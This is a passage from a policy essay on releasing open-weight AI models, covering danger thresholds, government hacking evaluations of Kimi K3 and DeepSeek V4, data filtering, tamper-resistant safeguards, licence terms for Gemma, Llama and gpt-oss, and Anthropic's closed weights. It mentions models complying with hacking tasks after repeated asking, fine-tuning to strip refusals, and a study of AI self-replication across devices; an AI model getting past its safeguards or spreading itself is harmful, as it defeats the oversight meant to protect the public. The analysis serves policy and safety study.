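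The same calculation gives even earlier dates for biology. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as High. If open models trail by four to eight months, they would have matched it between mid-November 2025 and mid-March 2026. This is a rough guess, because it assumes the gap is the same in biology as in general ability. AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

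OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so an open model that matched it on every test might still be below the threshold. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also did no malicious fine-tuning, which an attacker could do.

The average gap is also a poor predictor of when open models will gain any particular ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps a few months later. Open models might catch up quickly if the jumps came from methods that are easy to copy, but could take much longer if the jumps depended on enormous computing power.

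### Kimi K3 and the missing biology tests

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
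| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks on which it could run any code it chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |

ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts at the network. The evaluators concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten doesn't show that Kimi K3 can successfully attack a well-defended company. It seems to fall short of High in cybersecurity, but by much less than gpt-oss, which failed on every simulated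 network that OpenAI tested it on a year earlier.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. AISI similarly found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied when asked a few more times. People don't need to change the weights if the published model already complies.

There is no comparable government assessment of these models' ability to help make biological weapons. In CAISI's general science tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% on a set of research-level problems, slightly above Opus 4.6's 72%. This is weak evidence of danger, for the same reason that Gemma 4's high science scores are. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 performs like GPT-5 is perhaps more worrying, because OpenAI deploys the GPT-5 family with its safeguards for High capability in biology, while anyone who downloads DeepSeek V4 can run it without such safeguards.

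This leaves a gap in the marginal-risk argument. A developer that wants to justify the biological risk of a release by pointing to Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 first needs to know how much those models would help someone make a biological weapon. Without good tests, it might treat a harmless rival model as dangerous and conclude that its own dangerous model adds no risk.

### If an open model has already crossed the threshold

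After the fifth release in the invented example, a sixth developer has a model that also scores 60. If the developer keeps the weights private, its users lose the benefits, while attackers lose very little because they can use the fifth model. The marginal-risk argument is strong here, and applying a threshold without exception would seem almost pointless.

But suppose the sixth model scores 63. The threshold no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, because the best open model is already past it. Harm can still increase above 60, so the developer would need a second limit, and would again be tempted to treat three more points as negligible.

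A fixed threshold therefore can't keep dangerous abilities out of public hands if even one capable developer doesn't apply one, though it can stop a careful developer from being the first to release an open model that crosses it. This may delay such a release by only a few months, but AISI thinks such a delay is valuable because defenders can use the best closed models to prepare in the meantime.

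### Filtering the training data

A developer could also try to make more capable open models less dangerous. One approach is to leave hazardous material out of the training text, so that a model can be good at most subjects but poor at, say, growing pathogens.

OpenAI halved some of gpt-oss's biology data and found almost no effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where they trained fairly small models from scratch and filtered out text about dangerous biology much more thoroughly. The filtered models knew far less about the subject than unfiltered ones but performed about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted extensive further training on the missing material, which makes filtering much more durable than refusal training.

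The main failure was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. This is a serious weakness in a model that can browse the web, as gpt-oss can. Filtering would still help if the most important details aren't online, or if a novice wouldn't know what to search for.

Filtering is less promising for hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that weak general skills were gpt-oss's main limitation there, and a developer can't filter out the ability to plan or write code without ruining the model for ordinary programmers.

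### Safeguards that resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build models that are hard to retrain for harmful uses. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. Wallace and colleagues suggest that such methods may be necessary for developers to keep releasing open models safely, citing Tamirisa and colleagues (2024).

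The results so far are discouraging. Qi and colleagues re-examined several of these defences and found that modest changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could often defeat them. Other researchers reported in 2025 that brief fine-tuning could restore knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a finished model. A defender has to anticipate every way of retraining the weights, because an attacker with a private copy can keep trying until one works.

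These methods may still be worth using. If they raised the cost of retraining a model from a few hundred dollars to a few hundred thousand, they would stop many people who would otherwise try it. But one skilled person could pay that cost and share the retrained model, so a developer shouldn't assume the higher cost protects everyone. AISI similarly says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

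### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own servers first, give the weights to a few trusted testers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot did a brief version of this with Kimi K3. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days after launch. UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their hacking tests on 23 July, which left four days to act on them. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

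A gap of several months would give outsiders time to test the model's biology capabilities and try malicious fine-tuning. The developer could also see how people tried to misuse the model while it could still close their accounts. But the final open release would still be irreversible, and a trusted tester could leak the weights early. If a rival publishes a similar model during the gap, the developer can also argue that waiting longer would achieve nothing.

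Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and they call for broader investment in protecting society against biological attacks and hacking. Better defences, unlike a developer's own safeguards, would also reduce harm from models whose developers never set a threshold.

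## What do licence terms add once the weights are public?

Licence terms give a developer some power over companies that use or distribute its model, but almost none over an anonymous person who already has the file. They are therefore a weak safeguard against the attackers whom danger thresholds are mainly about. Google restricted what people could do with the first three generations of Gemma, then released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of banned uses. OpenAI had already released gpt-oss under the same licence, adding only a requirement that users obey the law. Because these licences restrict so little, the case for the releases depends even more on whether the models are below the thresholds.

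### What a licence can do

A licence permits something the owner could otherwise object to. If a user breaks its conditions, the developer may be able to sue for breach of contract, because the user agreed to the terms, or for copyright infringement, because the user copied the weights without permission. The contract claim may fail against someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to the terms. The copyright claim is uncertain because lawyers still disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, since an automated process produced the numbers.

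A licence can affect what people do even if nobody sues. A bank's lawyers will read it before the bank uses the model, and a website that hosts copies will probably respond to a letter from Google, because organisations like these can be found and have money and a reputation to lose. But the licence is a text file distributed with the weights, and the model runs the same way for someone who breaks the terms.

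### The Gemma Terms

The current version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, dated 1 April 2026, still covers the older Gemma models but excludes Gemma 4. People accept the terms by using a model, wherever they got it. They must obey the law and follow the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities" and content that violates other people's rights. Google can update the policy, so it could in principle ban a misuse that nobody had thought of when it released the model.

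Anyone who shares Gemma or a modified version must write the same restrictions into their own agreement with users, supply a copy of the Gemma Terms and label the files they changed. If everyone complies, the restrictions bind every later recipient, however many times the model has been fine-tuned. They also cover a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

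If someone breaks the terms, Google may end their licence, and they must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is violating the agreement. It could restrict a copy running on its own cloud, but it has no obvious way to reach one on a private laptop. The terms also don't let Google recall a model from people who have followed the rules, even if it later discovers the model is dangerous.

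Google enforces a similar list of banned uses on its hosted products. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse there. Google cannot use either to check what people do with downloaded copies of Gemma.

### The Llama licence

Meta's licences for its Llama models combine rules about harm with rules about competition. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires users to obey the law and an acceptable-use policy. The policy forbids generating fake reviews or passing off the model's output as human, and it requires developers to tell users about any known dangers of their AI systems. Requiring developers to disclose these dangers could do some good even where no law does so.

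The commercial rules limit who may use the model. A company must ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. A company that passes that number later doesn't need permission. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals when it first appeared in the Llama 2 licence.

Meta also withheld the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. They may still use products that others build with the models. The Decoder reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" about the EU's AI Act. Developers elsewhere must display a "Built with Llama" label and begin the names of their own versions with "Llama". None of these commercial, regional or naming rules makes the model harder to misuse.

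### Apache 2.0 and the gpt-oss usage policy

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. Contributors also give users permission to use any of their patents that the work needs, but a user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that permission. OpenAI advertises these patent terms as freedom from "patent risk" in its notes for developers, *gpt-oss*. This slightly exaggerates the protection, since a company that had nothing to do with gpt-oss could still claim that the model infringes its patents.

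OpenAI added a usage policy in a separate file, *USAGE POLICY*, which is two sentences long for the smaller model. In the first sentence, OpenAI hopes that people will use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically. In the second, users "agree to comply with all applicable law". Hugging Face fairly calls the policy "minimal".

The legal status of OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss is unclear. OpenAI says on its help page that Apache 2.0 allows broad use "subject to" the policy, but Apache 2.0 contains no such condition, and the policy doesn't mention any penalty for breaking it. This hardly matters in practice, because the policy only requires users to obey the law, which they had to do anyway. At most, it gives OpenAI a contract claim against someone who has already broken the law.

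| Clause | Gemma Terms (Gemma 1 to 3) | Llama 4 licence | gpt-oss (Apache 2.0 and usage policy) | Apache 2.0 alone (Gemma 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A list that Google can update, and anything illegal | A list, and anything illegal | Anything illegal | None in the licence |
| Passing the terms on | Use restrictions, a copy of the terms and a notice | A notice with every copy | The licence and existing notices | The licence and existing notices |
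| Very large companies | No limit | Need permission above 700 million monthly users | No limit | No limit |
| Regions | No exclusions | Multimodal models not licensed to people or companies based in the EU | No exclusions | No exclusions |
| Naming | No duty | "Built with Llama" label; model names begin with "Llama" | No duty | No duty |
| After a breach | Google may restrict use or end the licence; the user must then delete all copies | Meta may end the licence | The usage policy names no penalty | No use restriction to breach |

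### Why Google changed the licence

When Google launched Gemma 4 in April 2026, it said it had changed the licence because developers had asked it to and because it wanted them to build "without restrictive barriers". It also promised "digital sovereignty", meaning complete control over their data, infrastructure and models. The old terms fitted badly with that promise, because a government that wants to run its own AI won't like a clause that lets an American company restrict its use remotely, even if the company would struggle to do so. In a separate post, Google linked the new licence to more than 20 years of open-source work and said that open technology is good for the company as well as its users.

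Google didn't explain in the launch announcement how it had weighed losing the use restrictions against these benefits. Many developers were pleased, and some thought the new licence mattered more than Gemma 4's benchmark scores.

Meta made the same change that August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" licence after the "janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, who approved of the lack of commercial restrictions but pointed out that Meta had not released the training data or code.

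European law may give companies another reason to use permissive licences. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Article 53 of the AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. A model whose licence bans certain uses might not qualify. In that case, a developer could avoid some documentation by dropping the bans, even though outsiders need documentation more when a licence sets no limits on use.

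But Meta has not given up restrictive licences. On 15 October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters. According to Financial Express's *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model to others through an API. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 similarly requires some users to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use (Willison, 2026).

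### One offence under four licences

Suppose a marketing firm in San Diego and an anonymous fraudster at home each use a downloaded model to write thousands of fake product reviews. Such reviews are illegal in the United States, so both break the Gemma Terms and the gpt-oss usage policy, which require users to obey the law. The Llama policy explicitly bans fake reviews.

If the firm uses Gemma 3 and a former employee tells Google, Google can end the firm's licence and demand that it delete the model. If the firm refuses, Google can sue it in Santa Clara County, California, the venue for all disputes under the Gemma Terms. The firm would probably comply, though it could switch to another model the same day. Meta could do much the same if the firm used Llama, and could cite a more specific clause.

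If the firm uses gpt-oss, OpenAI can accuse it of breaking a promise, but the usage policy doesn't require the firm to delete the model. If it uses Gemma 4, Google has no claim under the licence. Like anyone else, Google can report the firm to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

The fraudster has little to fear from any of the four licences. No developer receives logs from a private copy, and a fake review doesn't show which model wrote it. If investigators trace the fraudster through payments, prosecutors can bring a fraud case without mentioning the licence. Google or Meta could add its own claim, but losing permission to use Gemma would probably matter little to someone facing prison.

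### How terms get lost

A licence can bind later users only if people pass it on. On Hugging Face, Kenan023214 removed the gpt-oss usage policy file from a repository (*Delete USAGE_POLICY*). Anyone who downloads the model from there may never see the policy. The deletion may well be allowed, because Apache 2.0 requires people to keep copyright and attribution notices, and a usage policy is neither. One deletion doesn't show how common the practice is.

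Leaving the required notice out of a published version of Gemma 3 would be a clear breach. Researchers could measure how often this happens by sampling Gemma variants on Hugging Face and checking for the notice and the use restrictions. This would show how many publishers include the required terms, but not how people use the models in private.

Enforcement is harder to measure. If Google sent a warning letter and the recipient quietly took a model down, there might be no public record. A lack of lawsuits wouldn't mean Google had accepted violations either, because the Gemma Terms state that it keeps its rights even if it doesn't use them.

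### Are use restrictions a safety measure?

The best argument for licence terms is that companies build most of the products people use. A company that has to accept a list of banned uses may write its own rules, train its staff and watch for abuse. Google could also ask a website to remove an "uncensored" version of Gemma 3 if the publisher had left out the required restrictions, which it would have no such grounds to do under Apache 2.0. Other copies would survive, but casual users would have slightly more trouble finding one.

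These benefits are real for everyday harms such as scams, fake reviews and harassment. But danger thresholds cover much worse harms, such as attacks that could kill thousands of people. Someone prepared to release a pathogen has already accepted the risk of life in prison or death, so a possible contract claim in California won't deter them.

A licence might still help with METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model for its own research and publishes the new weights. A start-up has lawyers and investors, so it would probably obey a clause against publishing such a model without testing it. The Gemma Terms don't contain such a clause. They require the start-up to pass on a list of banned uses, and a terrorist who downloads the new model can ignore the list.

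### Do the restrictions mainly protect the developer?

Meta's 700 million user limit and $20 million revenue limit protect its business. They can also be easier to enforce than a ban on misuse, because a company that sells access to a model has to advertise. One reasonable defence of these commercial clauses is that a developer may publish more if its largest competitors can't resell its work for free. That defence concerns how to pay for open models and has little to do with safety.

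Bans on harmful uses bring in no money, but they help a developer protect its reputation, because it can point out that it never allowed the harmful use. The objection to them is that they deter cautious users rather than those who would cause harm. Black Duck's *Understanding Apache's Stance on Joke Licenses and Category X* explains that the Apache Software Foundation, which wrote Apache 2.0, bars its own projects from including code under licences with vague moral conditions such as "Don't be evil". The foundation does this partly because nobody has the job of deciding what counts as evil and partly because its more cautious users see a legal risk.

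Licence restrictions can deter cautious users with legitimate purposes. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model because its licence bans "dangerous" activities and the hospital handles dangerous pathogens, while a criminal downloads the model without reading the licence. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* includes an entry for people who aren't sure whether the Llama licence permits what they want to do. One commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argued that open source should mean "unrestricted use".

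This objection is strong against broad or changeable lists of banned uses. It is much weaker against a narrow ban on, say, making biological weapons, which would inconvenience almost no honest user. But such a ban would also achieve very little, since making biological weapons is already a serious crime. Google's move to Apache 2.0 therefore seems to have reduced safety only slightly while considerably benefiting legitimate users.

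### What Apache 2.0 leaves to the assessment

Google can't revoke Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence for people who follow its terms. It could release Gemma 5 under stricter terms, but it couldn't impose them on existing copies of Gemma 4, even if it found the model more dangerous than it had thought. Since users can also train away the model's refusals, the main protections against the most serious harms are the criminal law and Google's judgment that Gemma 4 can't do enough damage to cross a danger threshold.

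Google loosened the licence for Gemma 4, the same generation for which it published no results on hacking or CBRN knowledge. Meta has since published a few of the missing results in its Muse Glimmer model card, where Gemma 4 31B scored 50.6% on SecureBio's molecular biology test, 54.0% on its human pathogen test and 43.5% on its virology test. These scores are well above the expert scores and roughly three to six points above those Meta reported for gpt-oss-120b in an earlier comparison. Gemma 4 therefore appears to be at least as good as gpt-oss at written biology questions, though the ranking is uncertain because Meta may have set up the two comparisons differently.

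A developer can combine a permissive licence with a published assessment, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. The model is generally weaker than Muse Spark, the closed model Meta derived it from, so Meta's framework didn't require a full assessment. Meta still rated its risks as moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control. It tested the model directly in chemistry and biology, where Muse Glimmer scored below Gemma 4 31B on all three SecureBio tests. It inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark's.

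According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta says it gave the larger Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that the model passed release criteria based on Meta's safety framework. The $20 million clause in the licence provides no way to check either claim.

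## Why has Anthropic released no model weights?

Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models private, and its main statement on open weights doesn't explain why. Safety is a good reason to withhold its newest models, which depend on safeguards that run on a company's servers. It is a much weaker reason to withhold an old or small model that would add little to what people can already download. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't appear to rule out releasing such a model, so the company seems to be withholding more than its policy requires. Either caution or commercial interest would explain that choice.

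### What Anthropic keeps closed

As of December 2026, Anthropic was not known to have released the weights of any Claude model, and CBS News describes Claude as a closed-weight model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, the public can use Fable through Anthropic's platforms and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Only approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos.

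Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic hasn't published any weaker models alongside its closed ones.

### What Anthropic has said

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the debate about open source AI a "red herring" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that large language models are fundamentally opaque. Nobody can read a model's weights to see how it works, as people can with the code of ordinary open-source software.

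Twenty-five companies signed the industry letter defending open-weight models on Friday 24 July 2026, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the weekend (Constantin, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign. The companies wrote the letter after the launch of Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese labs it suspected of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

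Amodei replied within days in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so he thought it made no difference whether Chinese companies published weights. To prevent this, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

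On misuse, his secondary concern, he did think open weights could be riskier, since developers can hardly monitor or recall them. He still opposed banning American businesses from using them, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Instead, he wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

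Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, was less open-minded about open models that October. "By definition, there's more risk with them," he said, according to Bergen and Mackenzie in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*. If open models are riskier by definition, testing can't show otherwise. Princen also leads sales to start-ups, some of which could use a free model instead of Claude.

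All these remarks are about open models in general. It's reasonable to infer that Amodei's worries about monitoring and recall are part of why Claude stays closed, but he doesn't say so in the July statement, and he doesn't discuss whether Anthropic might publish an older model's weights.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy protects weights

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In early versions, a model that reached a danger threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 safeguards were meant to stop people with modest resources from misusing a model and to make its weights harder to steal.

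In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 security. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, and would need a hardware security device, a stated reason and another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

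Like OpenAI's security rules for High models, ASL-3 security came close to ruling out open weights.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy a model unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels" (*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). It explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that its top level of security for weights, SL5, was "currently not possible".

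Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out these thresholds and protections:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for weights, industry-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
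| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research unusual ways to reach much higher security, and keep logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's SL4, with controls on insiders |

A fourth threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. The recommendations for this threshold are mostly to monitor the model and limit what it can do.

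### Could Anthropic publish an old model under its policy?

Anthropic doesn't mention publishing weights in its table of thresholds, and the protections in the table apply only to models that reach a threshold. Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic gave in 2024 as an example of a simpler model that could scan text quickly and economically, seems very unlikely to reach any of them. If it doesn't, nothing in the table would prevent Anthropic from publishing its weights.

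Anthropic also had security controls for ASL-2, the level below ASL-3, so it guarded its weaker models to some extent. But protecting weights from theft doesn't commit a company to never releasing them. It might protect a weak model's weights simply because they are valuable.

The reasoning behind version 3 even makes a release somewhat easier to defend. Anthropic writes that its earlier policy aimed to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It uses this to explain why it won't promise to stop while others continue. But if combined risk is what matters, releasing an old Claude model weaker than Kimi K3 would add very little. Other developers have used this marginal-risk argument to justify publishing weights.

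### Safety

The safety argument is strongest for Anthropic's latest models. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Someone with Fable's weights could remove those safeguards and would probably end up with something close to Mythos, which Anthropic gives only to organisations it has vetted.

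Anthropic would also struggle to make the argument that OpenAI made for gpt-oss. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low. Passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more but called the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. It can still launch a closed model with extra safeguards despite this uncertainty, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, but it couldn't take that precaution with an open model.

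Anthropic's monitoring has also found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", the company revealed in 2026. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs Claude on a closed system.

This reasoning doesn't apply well to old models. Anyone who wants a model without monitoring can already download Kimi K3, and would have little use for the weights of Claude 3 Haiku.

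However, Anthropic recently gave a reason to worry about small models. On 12 October 2026, it published a study of how AI might copy itself across internet-connected devices such as household appliances and industrial sensors. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could already perform some of the steps, as Volný's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* reports, but no model in the study could reliably spread by itself. The finding is a good reason not to assume that small models are safe. It is weaker evidence about how much risk one more small model would add, since gpt-oss-20b and most of the Gemma 4 models are below 30 billion parameters and already public.

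### Commercial interest

Anthropic has more to lose from free models than Google or Meta, which also have advertising businesses. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI tools, citing the company's stock market filing. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which gives it a good reason not to encourage customers to switch to open models.

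But the same filing makes it hard to argue that an old model is too valuable to give away. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter it reported came from models less than six months old, and a model from early 2024 presumably accounted for only a small part of the rest.

The weights would also show competitors how Anthropic designed the model, and a free Claude might draw customers away from the cheaper paid versions. Critics of gpt-oss worried that Chinese companies would learn from it. Amodei wants to keep those companies behind, so he may well have the same worry about Claude. Keeping the weights secret could protect both Anthropic's profits and the American lead he cares about, so the two motives are difficult to separate.

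Amodei wrote in July that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". He was discussing a ban on other companies' models, so his denial doesn't cover Anthropic's decision to withhold the weights of its own. A commercial motive would also be legitimate. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

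OpenAI's conduct suggests that commercial interest alone isn't decisive. It also lives mainly by selling access to AI models, and it published gpt-oss anyway.

### Opaque weights and the lack of a small model

Amodei's "red herring" argument might also explain why Anthropic doesn't publish weights. If outsiders can't read the weights, releasing them brings fewer of the benefits people expect from open-source software, such as many volunteers finding and fixing mistakes.

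He is right about that difference, but people can still adapt a model and run it privately without being able to read it. Researchers also need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, so its opacity is a reason to give them the weights. Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that harmless open models provide value to businesses, developers and researchers. His view of the difference therefore seems at most a minor reason for keeping Claude closed.

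Another possible explanation is that Anthropic has no model suitable for release, but this could explain little more than a delay. A version of Claude that runs well across thousands of server chips might be awkward on a laptop, and adapting it for public release would take staff and computing time away from Claude's paying customers. However, Anthropic has made smaller Claude models for years, and researchers would welcome even a model that is inconvenient to run. Anthropic could presumably also derive an open model from a closed one, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer.

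### What Anthropic publishes instead

Anthropic shares much of its safety research, which Amodei also regards as a public good. The shared work includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with some redactions, and to have outside experts review them in some circumstances.

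Anthropic also releases software. The Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI models to data and other programs. Petri, released in October 2025, uses AI agents to hold long test conversations with a model and look for bad behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing the internal steps that lead to a model's answer, and demonstrated it on small Gemma and Llama models. Outsiders can use Petri on Claude through the API, but they can use the tracing code only on models whose weights they have. Anthropic's contribution to open interpretability research therefore depends partly on other companies' open weights.

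Anthropic has also worked on making open-weight models safer. Amodei cites joint research with the company AE Studio on modular training, which he thinks may be a promising way to do this.

Without Claude's weights, outside researchers can't try malicious fine-tuning on it unless Anthropic lets them. They also can't examine its internal activity, as *BioRefusalAudit* did with Gemma, or keep a copy to test again in five years with better tools. External reviewers of a Risk Report may see the full text, but reading Anthropic's account of its tests can't replace running new ones.

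Unlike a downloaded copy, a closed model can also change or disappear while people are using it. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion piece, reports that AI researchers found Anthropic covertly limiting their work on Fable 5. Anthropic responded by making the limits visible. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, which later led the British government to study the effects of losing access to American models.

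### Does closure concentrate power?

Anthropic's critics say it wants to keep control of a powerful technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". He accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily follow. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg also warned against rules that risked "concentrating power", and describes his warning as ironic because his own platforms reach about 43% of the world's population.

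In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply from mid-August. Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models take so much computing power to train and run. Open models need it too, so he thought they only partly solved the problem. He said that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models, and that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

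The point about computing power is sound for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people could run themselves, but weaker for gpt-oss-20b, which runs on an ordinary computer. Open weights also let many hosting companies compete on price, even for a huge model, while customers who want Claude have to accept Anthropic's terms wherever they buy it.

Most of this argument concerns rules for other people's models. Anthropic could support others' right to publish weights while keeping its own private, and signing the July letter wouldn't have obliged it to release anything. OpenAI and Google signed and kept their best models closed, so the complaint about power applies to all three frontier companies. The complaint about research access applies more to Anthropic, because outsiders can at least study gpt-oss and Gemma.

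### Similar thresholds, opposite decisions

Anthropic's first weapons threshold closely resembles OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after finding that the model was below High. Anthropic has released no weights, even for its early models, which were surely weaker than gpt-oss.

The threshold alone therefore can't explain either decision. A company that takes its threshold seriously won't publish a model above it, but it still has to decide whether to publish the models below it. That depends on how far it trusts its tests, how much good it thinks a release would do, what it would lose in sales, and whether it thinks other companies' releases make its own harmless. OpenAI gave some of this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. Anthropic has had less occasion to, because companies rarely have to justify keeping a model's weights private.

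Amodei wants open models to be tested to determine whether they are too risky. Applying his proposal to Anthropic's own models would be a good way to find out how much of its reason for withholding weights is safety. The company could put one of its oldest models through malicious fine-tuning and publish the results. If the model proved dangerous, that would be a strong argument for keeping it closed and a warning about similar models already public. If it proved harmless and Anthropic still withheld the weights, safety would be a much less convincing explanation.

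## Has a threshold ever stopped a release, and who could enforce one?

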